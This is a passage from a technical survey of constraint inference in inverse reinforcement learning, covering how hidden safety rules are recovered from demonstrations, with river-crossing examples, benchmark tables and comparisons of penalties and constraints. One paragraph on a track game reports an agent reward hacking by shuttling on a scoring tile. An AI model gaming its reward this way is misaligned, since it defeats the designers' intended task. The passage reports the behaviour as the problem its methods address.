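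Comparing people with different preferences helps distinguish a preference from a constraint. If only people who love grass avoid the water, they may just prefer grass, but if people who love rocks avoid it too, a shared prohibition becomes more plausible. On a 6×6 grid with ten recordings from each group, the software correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several dry cells that neither group had visited. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the limited coverage of the recordings, so learning the reward did not fix the older method's main weakness.

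### When actions have uncertain results

Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only if each action has one definite result. In a random environment, weighting runs by their returns makes the model overestimate how often people gamble. Suppose a traveller can take a bridge for a certain return of 1, or a raft that gives a return of 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. If the model weights each outcome by its probability and its exponentiated return, the raft gets 0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99 × e⁰ ≈ 221 and the bridge gets e¹ ≈ 2.7. The model then predicts that 99% of travellers will take the raft. When they don't, constraint inference would conclude that the raft is forbidden, although its expected return of 0.1 is reason enough to avoid it.

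*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the problem to the entropy of the whole run, which mixes the randomness of the environment with that of the person's choices. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in each choice, given the state the person is in. An action's weight then depends on its expected return. The raft's expected return is 0.1, so its weight is e⁰·¹ ≈ 1.1, and the model predicts that 29% of travellers will take it.

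McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, reformulated the greedy algorithm using causal entropy. They also changed the constraint so that an action is acceptable if its probability of leading into a dangerous state is no higher than a tolerance for that state. A person who enters the state by bad luck has therefore not broken the constraint, as long as the risk was within the tolerance.

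The method can also infer the tolerance, setting it to the highest risk that any demonstrator accepted, or higher if some state would otherwise have no permitted action. A single reckless demonstrator can therefore raise the tolerance for everyone.

McPherson and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid where each move had a 0.1 chance of going in a random other direction. With 100 demonstrations, the first five constraints it chose were correct. The sixth was wrong and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrators had used. The algorithm also missed true constraints outside that area. They fixed the tolerance at 0.25 for every state, so the experiment did not test whether the algorithm could learn the tolerance. The causal version needs computation of the same order as the original, so it is the better default in a random environment.

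### When demonstrators make mistakes

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm fails if the recordings contain a single violation, but the method in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) can learn from imperfect demonstrations. According to Liu and colleagues, it samples a candidate set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then computes how likely the demonstrations would be given that set and penalty. Repeating this over many samples produces a probability distribution over constraints.

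A finite penalty makes a violation improbable rather than impossible. At the river, the penalty that best fits nine long crossings and one short one is about 6.2, which gives a short crossing a probability of one in ten. The log-likelihood is then −3.3, compared with −36 without a penalty, so the evidence for a constraint is overwhelming despite the violation.

A distribution over constraints also shows which conclusions are uncertain. Suppose we know that the short bridge is forbidden, and the ford initially has a 50% chance of being forbidden. The table shows the probability that the ford is forbidden, given that every recorded person took the long bridge.

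| Steps to cross by the ford | After 2 recordings | After 10 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The probability for the slow ford hardly changes. A cautious agent could avoid the ford for that reason, but the greedy algorithm would leave it unmarked, just like a crossing that many people have used safely.

Papadimitriou and colleagues suggest using this uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to collect next. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) develops the idea for continuous spaces by choosing start and goal positions that should make the next demonstration informative. At the river, the program could have someone start beside the slow ford. If that person still walked to the long bridge, the ford would probably be forbidden.

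People can also supply bad examples on purpose. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort recordings into groups such as good, bad and very bad, and say roughly how far apart the groups are. At each step, the algorithm either switches one feature between "constraint" and "not a constraint" or slightly changes its penalty. It keeps any change that explains the sorting better. To avoid getting stuck on its first good guess, it also keeps some worse changes, each with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old.

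This avoids working out a new policy for every candidate, and it can distinguish serious violations from minor ones. In one test, a simulated agent had to avoid two regions with hidden penalties of 10 and 100. The method requires recorded violations, and its basic version also needs a list of features that might be constraints.

### Beyond small grids

These algorithms work best when there are few states. The greedy algorithm has to examine every state, and Liu and colleagues note that sampling sets of forbidden states becomes intractable in a continuous space. A neural network can represent the constraint instead, but most methods for training one have the agent explore, and the agent may break the constraint while exploring.

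*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) fits a model of the robot's dynamics to safe demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward. Since the demonstrators didn't take these better paths, the method treats them as examples of violations, without a robot having to carry them out. It also looks for places where a demonstrator could gain by moving slightly in some direction but doesn't, which suggests that a limit lies there.

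On simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered constraints more accurately and produced safer behaviour than existing methods that learn from fixed recordings. It used less data and no unsafe examples. The method relies on demonstrators who choose well and on a dynamics model that is accurate near their paths. If the model wrongly predicts that a car can take a bend at high speed, the method may misattribute the driver's braking to a rule.

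## Simulated robots and highway driving: learning constraints with neural networks

The state of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, consists of 113 numbers, so Scobee and Sastry's state-by-state search is impossible. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that estimates whether any action is allowed in any given state. The method needs a simulator in which an agent can practise, but not a model of how the environment responds to actions. The paper illustrates the problem of unspecified constraints with two bridges, one of which has a lion on it that is missing from the simulator.

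### The training loop

For each state s and action a, the network outputs a feasibility ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed and 0 means forbidden. The feasibility of a run is the product of the feasibilities of its steps, so one forbidden step brings the whole product close to 0. Training repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn as much nominal reward as it can while avoiding whatever the network currently marks as infeasible.
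2. Record runs of this policy.
3. Compare them with the expert's demonstrations. Raise the feasibility of what the expert does more often than the policy, and lower the feasibility of what the policy does more often than the expert.
4. Go back to step 1 with the new constraint.

Step 3 comes from the maximum entropy model. Anwar and colleagues took Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, put ζ in place of the all-or-nothing test of whether a run is allowed, and worked out how the logarithm of the likelihood changes with the network's parameters:

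> gradient = average of ∇ log ζ(run) over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ(run) over the policy's runs

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which to adjust the parameters to increase the quantity after it. If the expert and the policy behave alike, the two averages cancel and the constraint stops changing.

Suppose every demonstration at the river uses the long bridge, and the network starts by treating both bridges as fully feasible. The table shows how often a maximum entropy policy takes the short bridge as that bridge's feasibility falls.

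| Feasibility of the short bridge | Share of the policy's runs that use it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.01 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 5% |

No demonstration uses the short bridge, so nothing offsets the downward push on its feasibility. The push is proportional to the share in the second column, so it weakens as the policy stops using the short bridge. The feasibility has to fall a long way before that happens, because the short bridge earns 4 points more.

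For step 1, the researchers used PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. They set a very small budget instead of zero because the network's output never quite reaches 1, so a budget of zero would rule out every policy.

A network could also match the demonstrations by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood:

> penalty = δ × sum of (1 − ζ(run)) over the demonstrations and the policy's runs

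The constant δ lies between 0 and 1, and they used 0.5 or 0.6. The penalty pulls feasibilities back towards 1 unless the demonstrations support lowering them. It has no direct effect on places that neither the expert nor the policy has visited, where the output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Training a new policy after every small change to the constraint would be very slow. The method therefore reuses runs of an older policy and gives each step an importance weight:

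> weight = new feasibility of the step / old feasibility of the step

If an update cuts a step's feasibility from 0.8 to 0.4, the step gets a weight of 0.5, since a policy trained under the new constraint would take it less often. These weights become unreliable once the constraint has changed a lot, so the program estimates how much the old policy differs from the one the new constraint would produce. When the difference passes a threshold, the program stops updating the constraint and trains a new policy. In tests on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, removing either the weights or the early stopping made performance worse.

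### A track game and two robots

The first experiment used a game in which an agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track. The agent earns 3 points each time it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar sign. An unconstrained agent learned to step back and forth on one such tile, because this earned more than driving around the track. This is an example of reward hacking. The method learned a constraint from a single demonstration of 200 steps, and this constraint made the agent drive around the track as intended.

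The other experiments used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. Both earned reward for distance in any direction and could move more easily backwards. The hidden constraint forbade positions more than 3 units behind the origin. Anwar and colleagues gave their method 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, and compared it with two alternatives. One trained an ordinary classifier to tell expert runs from unconstrained ones. The other adapted GAIL, an imitation method in which a network learns to distinguish the expert from the agent, and added the logarithm of that network's output to the known reward. Their method and the adapted GAIL both matched the expert, while the classifier did much worse.

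The two successful methods gave different results when the researchers applied the constraints learned with Ant to other robots. One was an Ant with two disabled legs, and the other was Point, a simple robot rewarded for circling the origin. Only the constraint from the new method let these robots reach expert-level performance. With the constraints from the other two methods, the robots never broke the rule but earned less than agents with no constraint, which suggests those constraints forbade too much.

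This supports the conjecture of Ray and colleagues that costs transfer between jobs, since Point had a different body and a different task. But the test was easy because the hidden rule was a single boundary line. For the transfer to Point, the researchers also trained the constraint network on the robot's position alone, so it could not rely on irrelevant details of how Ant moves its legs.

### A benchmark with planted constraints

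Each research group had been testing its method with its own environments and demonstrations, which made results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests. Five are robot tasks with a forbidden region. In one, a cart balancing a pole earns up to ten times as much reward on the left, but must not go too far left.

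Two more tests use a highway simulation. The researchers cut recordings of traffic on German highways into 3,041 short scenarios. The agent drives one car, while the other cars follow their recorded paths. It has to reach its destination in time without leaving the road or hitting anything. One test has a hidden speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and the other requires a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars.

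The researchers set these limits themselves because they needed to know the true constraints to score a method, and nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers follow. They trained an agent that was given the limit and used its runs without violations as demonstrations, so the highway demonstrations also come from a program rather than from human drivers.

The limits also had to suit the simulation. Liu and colleagues tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but many of the recorded cars were already going faster at the start of a scenario. They also tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres, but even an agent that knew the rule often drove off the road to keep its distance. At a typical speed of 30 metres per second, the final minimum gap of 20 metres gives a driver two-thirds of a second, compared with the usual advice of two seconds. Doing well on this benchmark shows that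 a method can recover a planted rule, but it is little evidence of whether the method could recover the judgement of a careful driver.

The benchmark measures both the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the planted constraint, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent earns before its first violation. Both are necessary because a policy can avoid violations without doing the task well. For example, a car that stands still never breaks a speed limit, but it earns little reward.

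### Representing uncertainty about the constraint

Liu and colleagues also introduced VICRL, a method that estimates a range of possible feasibilities for each state and action. For each pair, a network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution, a bell-shaped or skewed curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. With parameters 20 and 20, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.08. A single estimate of 0.5 would not show this difference.

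Training adjusts the distributions to make the demonstrations likely, but keeps them close to a starting distribution unless the data justify a change. The agent then has to satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where the network's predictions are uncertain.

The table shows the highway results. GACL is the adapted GAIL, and MECL is Liu and colleagues' name for the 2021 method.

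| Method | Speed limit: violation rate | Speed limit: feasible reward | Distance: violation rate | Distance: feasible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 14% | −19.1 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

GACL had the lowest violation rates, but its cars went off the road far more often than those of the other methods. The rewards of the other three methods varied so much between runs (standard deviation about 11) that the differences among them mean little. VICRL broke the rule less often than MECL, but still did so in about a quarter of runs with the speed limit and almost a third with the distance rule. All the methods also had trouble preventing collisions, especially under the distance rule. When Liu and colleagues imposed both limits at once, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell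 sharply.

Results on the robot tasks were just as uneven. VICRL's violation rate ranged from 0% on HalfCheetah to 59% on a swimming robot. MECL had no violations on Ant but broke the rule in 40% of runs on HalfCheetah, where Anwar and colleagues had reported expert-level behaviour. They had counted violations per step, which gives a much lower rate than counting per run when each run contains only a few violations. Even so, the gap suggests MECL is sensitive to how researchers set it up.

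### Noise and rule-breaking demonstrations

Real robots don't always move as intended, and real experts sometimes break rules, so Liu and colleagues tested both problems on the robot tasks. They first added random noise to the robots' movements at every step. The methods mostly worked until the noise reached a standard deviation of about 0.1. A little noise even helped MECL and the classifier, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

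Rule-breaking demonstrations did more damage. The researchers made the expert take random actions, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs contained violations. As this share rose, the trained agents broke the rule more often and earned less. GACL and the classifier deteriorated most. MECL was the most robust, though it also deteriorated badly at 80%. Its robustness may be partly due to the network never outputting exactly 0, so a single violation does not rule out a constraint.

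In a test on small grids, where the true constraint is easy to draw, most of the methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they learned were usually larger than the true ones. The terms meant to favour small constraints had only a limited effect.

### Constraints that hold on average

All these methods assume that the expert avoids forbidden steps altogether, or at least tries to. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) developed a method for experts who follow a soft constraint, such as using at most 3 units of energy per run on average. They argue that soft constraints suit random environments better, because an agent there can rarely eliminate the chance of a violation.

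Their method fixes the budget d in advance and learns a cost function to go with it. This loses nothing, since doubling every cost and the budget describes the same constraint. The method keeps a collection of policies and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest return whose expected cost is within the budget, and add it to the collection.
2. Change the cost function so that even the cheapest policy in the collection costs as much as possible, while the expert's average cost stays within the budget.

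Suppose an expert at the river takes the short bridge in a quarter of all runs. The budget is 0.1, and a crossing can cost anything from 0 to 1. Without any costs, the best policy always takes the short bridge. Step 2 raises the cost of the short bridge as far as the expert's behaviour allows. The expert's average cost is 0.25 times the cost of a short crossing and must stay within the budget, so the cost of a short crossing can rise to 0.4. The best policy within the budget now takes the short bridge with probability 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, as the expert does. A method for finding hard constraints would learn only that people use both bridges.

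Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation converges to the expert's policy if no other policy earns the same return. The practical version loses this guarantee, because it replaces the search for the policy with the lowest constraint value with a weighted average over the collection. It still converged in their experiments. The mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was 0.02 to 0.08 on two grids and two versions of a cart-and-pole task, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the 2021 method. They note that the older method might have done better with more careful tuning.

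The new method can learn only one constraint at a time and needs more rounds of training. It also assumes that the expert chooses well. If the expert at the river took the short bridge less often than the rules allowed, out of habit, the method would infer a stricter limit than the real one.

### Asking for a level of confidence

A designer with only a few demonstrations may prefer a learned constraint that is too strict to one that is too loose. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

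In a lane change, for example, the feasibility of the manoeuvre is the fraction of people who would call it safe. This fraction is unknown, so the new method represents the uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution, as VICRL does. It then summarises the distribution by a low quantile rather than the mean, because the mean doesn't reflect how much data there is. At 90% confidence, it uses the value that the true fraction exceeds with probability 0.9.

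Suppose the distribution has parameters 9 and 1, so its mean is 0.9. The method would use a feasibility of 0.77. With ten times as much evidence, the parameters might be 90 and 10. The mean would still be 0.9, but the method would use a feasibility of 0.86. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at the same confidence level.

The designer can also use this to tell whether there are enough demonstrations. If the policy earns too little reward at the chosen confidence, the designer can collect more demonstrations or accept a lower confidence.

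The researchers tested the method on noisy versions of the benchmark's robot tasks. At 70% confidence, violation rates fell below 30% on every task except the cart and pole. On the walking robot, they set the confidence to 80% and supplied 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations. Violation rates eventually dropped below 20% in all three cases, and more demonstrations led to higher rewards. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

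The confidence level is the probability that the constraint is strict enough, while the violation rate measures how often the agent breaks the true rule. If the constraint isn't strict enough, the agent might break the true rule in every run or hardly ever. A violation rate below 30% is therefore compatible with 70% confidence but doesn't confirm it, though Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues take these rates as a sign that the confidence levels are accurate.

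### Learning safe behaviour without a constraint

Multiplying feasibilities over a whole run can make an agent too cautious. If each of 100 steps has a feasibility of 0.99, the run has a feasibility of only 0.37. The agent also gets little credit for returning to safety after a doubtful step, because later steps can't raise the product. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this with SafeQIL, an algorithm that doesn't try to infer a constraint.

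SafeQIL is a form of Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the future reward that will follow from each action in each state. A second network estimates the probability f that a state belongs with those in the demonstrations. The agent then learns from a mixture of two rewards:

> reward for a step = f × task reward + (1 − f) × ln f

The second part is a penalty, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. If the task reward is 1, a familiar state with f = 0.9 gives 0.89, while an unfamiliar one with f = 0.1 gives −1.97. An agent in an unfamiliar state can therefore increase its expected reward by returning to familiar ones. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state. Otherwise, the prospect of a large reward could draw the agent into states that no expert visited.

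People controlled the robots with a keyboard to record 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The table gives the average cost per run, with the reward in brackets.

| Task | Unconstrained agent | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 49 (27.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within boundaries | 392 (58.8) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
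| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, and it had a lower cost than the 2021 method on all four tasks. VICRL was at least as safe as SafeQIL on three tasks, but it failed at two of them. SafeQIL's agents were still unsafe, with costs above the usual benchmark limit of 25 on every task. The human demonstrators had no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL's agents on three of the four tasks.

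These averages come from only three training runs per method, and the runs vary widely. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, larger than its average cost. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the cap on the goal task, the average cost fell slightly, from 34 to 29, but costs varied much more between runs.

Another drawback of SafeQIL is that it produces a policy for one task but no separate constraint that a designer could reuse in other tasks.

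### Learning from recordings alone

SafeQIL and the methods in the benchmark let an agent practise while it is still learning what is forbidden, so it may break constraints during training. Offline methods avoid that risk by learning from fixed recordings. The main earlier offline method, ICSDICE (2024), uses recordings of an expert, but it also needs recordings of policies that may break the constraint. It looks for behaviour that would earn more reward than the expert's and treats that behaviour as evidence of what is forbidden.

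Zhang and colleagues removed the second set from constraint learning. Their method, CF-KKT, uses a model of the robot's dynamics to imagine the unsafe behaviour:

1. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration.
2. Change the actions at random in 64 different ways, and use the model to predict where each version would lead.
3. Add up the predicted reward of each version, including an estimate of what the robot could still earn afterwards.
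4. Keep the versions that beat the demonstration, and train the constraint network to mark them as forbidden.

The estimate in step 3 prevents a common mistake. A car that accelerates towards a bend earns more reward over the next few seconds, but it may then have to brake so hard that it loses time overall. Without the estimate, the method would wrongly classify the acceleration as forbidden.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every version kept in step 4 breaks the constraint somewhere if the expert optimises perfectly and the model and the estimate are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so the method will sometimes mark harmless behaviour as forbidden.

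They first tested the method on four mazes with hidden obstacles. They measured accuracy as the area marked unsafe on both the learned and true maps, divided by the area marked unsafe on at least one of them. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. They then ran tests on five robot tasks with hidden limits on speed, joint movement or position. The table shows the average number of unsafe steps in a run of 1,000.

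| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speed | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT was safer on all five tasks. The improvement was smallest on HalfCheetah, perhaps because a change in the robot's actions takes many steps to affect its position, so fewer of the imagined runs reach the forbidden region.

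The researchers learned the constraint from safe data alone, but they trained the robots' policies on the same 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe recordings that ICSDICE needs, after removing the steps that the learned constraint marked as forbidden. A designer with only safe demonstrations would have to train the policy in some other way.

The method also depends heavily on knowing the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network's estimate, unsafe steps rose to roughly two to six times their previous number across the five tasks. Unsafe steps fell again when they also trained the network to match how the true reward changes from one state or action to the next, but this training requires access to the true reward.

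## Demonstrations from several tasks: which constraints can be recovered

Someone helping in a kitchen avoids breaking plates whether they are making toast or washing up, even if nobody mentions the rule. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) presents a method that uses such shared rules to address the most common problem with constraints learned from demonstrations: they forbid too much. The method learns a single constraint from demonstrations of several tasks, each with a known reward.

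### Why one task is not enough

Suppose everyone recorded at the river is a commuter and takes the long bridge. The short bridge must be forbidden, since it would have saved them time. But the recordings don't show whether a ford, a meadow or a boatyard is forbidden, because all three are out of the commuters' way. Each may or may not be forbidden, so 2³ = 8 different constraints explain the commuters' behaviour equally well.

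Demonstrations from people with other goals narrow down the possible constraints. If anglers stand in the ford and children cross the meadow to school, both places must be safe, which leaves only two possible constraints. If someone then walks around the boatyard although cutting through it would be quicker, the boatyard must be forbidden.

Given demonstrations from the commuters alone, a learning algorithm tends to pick the strictest of the eight constraints, because its partly random policies sometimes enter all three places and the commuters never do. That choice doesn't affect a robot that commutes, but it would stop a robot sent to the ford from getting there.

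### Learning one constraint for many policies

Kim and colleagues treat learning as a game. One player chooses the constraint, and for each task another player chooses a policy. The game repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its expected cost within the limit under the current constraint.
2. Choose a new cost function that gives the policies trained so far as much cost as possible compared with the demonstrators, averaged over all the tasks. Only cost functions that keep every demonstrator within the limit are eligible.

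Pooling helps in the second step. If the anglers stand in the ford, a cost function that forbids the ford is ruled out, even for the commuting task.

Pooling demonstrations from several tasks relies on the rule being the same for every task. Cooks crack eggs on purpose, so a robot that learns from both cooks and people unpacking shopping could end up with no rule against breaking eggs as it unpacks.

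Kim and colleagues prove that if the tasks are a random sample, policies trained with the learned constraint on new tasks from the same source are, on average, nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward. The number of tasks required grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average, the policy for an unusual task can still be unsafe or earn little reward.

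### Recovering the walls of a maze

The researchers first tested single tasks, using a simulated four-legged robot with either a speed limit or a boundary line it must not cross. They told the program which kind of constraint to look for, so it only had to find one number. From 20 demonstrations, it recovered the slope of the line almost exactly and the speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006. When they added noise to the demonstrators' actions, the program no longer found the exact constraint, but its policies were as safe as the noisy demonstrators and earned more reward.

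The multi-task test used a maze on a 10×10 grid. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal cell in the rightmost column. The table shows the number of errors in the maps that Kim and colleagues published. None of the maps missed a real wall.

| How they learned the map | Free cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goals marked as wall (of 10) |
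|---|---|---|
| From one task | 15 | 7 |
| Average of ten maps, one per task | 16 | 6 |
| Maximum of the same ten maps | 33 | 10 |
| From all ten tasks together | 0 | 0 |

Averaging separate maps fails because each map marks most of the cells its demonstrators didn't visit as walls. If only one task uses a free cell, up to nine maps mark it as a wall. In joint training, demonstrations from that one task can be enough to mark the cell as free.

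This was a favourable test, because a program generated the demonstrations and the ten goals covered the whole right-hand side of the maze. In a real kitchen, some cupboards would probably not appear in any demonstration.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

Kim and colleagues need to know the reward for every task, but *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. It describes each policy by its expected feature totals, such as how long a car spends above a certain speed or close to another car, and assumes that the unknown cost is a weighted sum of these totals.

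Suppose the demonstrators follow policies π₁ to πₖ, all of which satisfy the constraint, and write f(π) for the feature totals of a policy π. Take any new policy whose totals are a mixture of theirs, so that f(π) = λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ), where the shares λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. If w contains the unknown weights and d is the unknown budget, then:

> C(π) = w · f(π) = λ₁C(π₁) + … + λₖC(πₖ) ≤ λ₁d + … + λₖd = d

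The new policy is therefore safe. The proof doesn't use the values of w and d or the demonstrators' rewards, and it works for any number of constraints at once. The demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks.

The guarantee makes the method very cautious. Suppose one safe driver spends 10 seconds above 50 km/h and none close to another car, while a second spends no time above 50 km/h and 4 seconds close to another car. A policy that spends 5 seconds above 50 km/h and 2 seconds close to another car is an equal mixture of the two, so the method counts it as safe. It excludes a policy with 10 and 4 seconds, which seems sensible, but it also excludes one with 0 and 0, because it does not assume that less speed or more distance is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the rewards are unknown and no further assumptions are made, only mixtures of the demonstrated behaviors are certain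 to be safe.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a four-way junction. The car needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. With fewer, the software sometimes found no policy among the mixtures, and the car then stopped before the junction for a return of 0. Every policy the software did find was safe, even when the researchers learned the constraints among defensive drivers and tested the car among aggressive ones.

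Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures can only replay what the demonstrators did, and may do very badly on a new task. This is too strong when the features are general. In one junction test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, yet the car learned to go straight ahead safely and with good returns. The objection is more convincing when the features are visits to individual states, since the car would then have to divide its time among those states as some mixture of the demonstrators did.

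### Constraint or penalty

All these methods learn a constraint and then have an agent optimise reward within it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, could instead be used to learn a penalty that is subtracted from the reward.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), argue that this is often enough. Learning a constraint usually involves nested searches for a cost function c, a Lagrange multiplier λ and a policy. But λc is itself a cost function, so if the search for c already covers every positive multiple of each candidate, the search for λ is redundant and the agent can optimise r − c.

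They compared this approach with MECL, the 2021 method for learning constraints with neural networks, on the five robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. They trained each method five times per task and summarised the results with four statistics, including the mean and the median. A basic version of their approach had a significantly lower violation rate than MECL on three of the four statistics. An improved version, which discouraged assigning costs to anything the demonstrators did, also had a significantly lower violation rate on three, and it earned significantly more reward on all four. But the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and results varied widely between runs. The experiment shows that a penalty can compete with a constraint, but not that dropping the multiplier caused the improvement.

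Lindner and colleagues had found the opposite. In their tests, cars with learned penalties usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. The results probably differ because Hugessen and colleagues mostly used forbidden regions and tested each penalty on the task it was learned from, while Lindner and colleagues used limits on expected cost and demonstrators with different rewards.

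With such limits, a single penalty may not work for everyone. Suppose the rule at the river allows the short bridge for at most a quarter of crossings. Commuters gain 4 points from using it and tourists gain 2, so both groups use it as often as the rule permits. A penalty can reproduce this mixed behaviour only if it cancels the gain exactly, so it must be 4 for commuters and 2 for tourists. Lindner and colleagues prove in general that a shared penalty may not exist. Kim and colleagues' method avoids this problem by using a separate multiplier for each task.

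A hard constraint raises a different problem, which appears only when circumstances change. In the original example, the short bridge has a return of 6 and the long bridge a return of 2. Any penalty above 4 reproduces the safe choice. Suppose the program learns a penalty of 5, and then the long bridge closes for repairs and a longer replacement opens.

| Steps by the long bridge | Return by the long bridge | Return by the short bridge, after the penalty | Agent with the penalty | Agent with the constraint |
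|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | Long | Long |
| 16 | −6 | 1 | Short | Long |

The penalised agent uses the unsafe bridge once the safe route takes more than 9 steps, while the constrained agent takes the safe route however long it is.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect in four grid worlds. They learned penalties and constraints with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, then raised that reward to between 2 and 15 and doubled the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Agents with the learned penalties entered forbidden cells, while agents with the learned constraints stopped entering them. The guarantee for constraints covers only places that are forbidden in both settings, and it does not hold for soft constraints. Soft constraints still hold up better than penalties when the reward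 changes.

Constraints take more data to learn. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples is larger for a constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 when γ = 0.9. The real difference may be smaller, since they compare upper bounds.

The right choice depends on why people avoid the short bridge. If it has a toll worth 5 points, an agent should pay the toll once the detour would lose it more than 5 points, and a constraint would force it to take a needlessly long walk. If the bridge might collapse, the agent should stay off it however long the detour is. We can't tell these two cases apart using recordings from when the long bridge took 8 steps. We could with recordings from after the repairs, because people would start paying a toll but would still avoid a dangerous bridge.

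Converting between the two forms is also easier than the debate suggests. Hugessen and colleagues point out that a designer can take a function learned as a penalty and use it as a constraint in the next task, with a new multiplier. In the river example, the designer would keep the information that the short bridge is penalized and ignore the penalty's size of 5.

### What demonstrations leave undetermined

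Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much behaviour reveals in the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is not. Their theorem describes every reward for which the demonstrated policy is optimal. Given one such reward, three kinds of change keep the policy optimal:

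- Potential shaping, which adds η(s) − γ × (expected η of the next state) to the reward for each action, where η is any function of the state. It works like a deposit that the agent pays on entering a place and gets back on leaving, so it cannot favour one policy over another.
- Adding any positive multiple of a cost function whose budget the demonstrator has used up.
- Lowering the reward for actions the demonstrator never takes.

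One of their examples has two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a rule that the agent may take the better action at most 75% of the time. The agent follows a maximum entropy model, so it would take the better action 88% of the time without the rule, and takes it exactly 75% of the time with the rule. An observer who ignores the rule will conclude that the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, while one who knows the rule can conclude only that they differ by at least that much, since the agent would behave the same way if the difference were 2 or 200.

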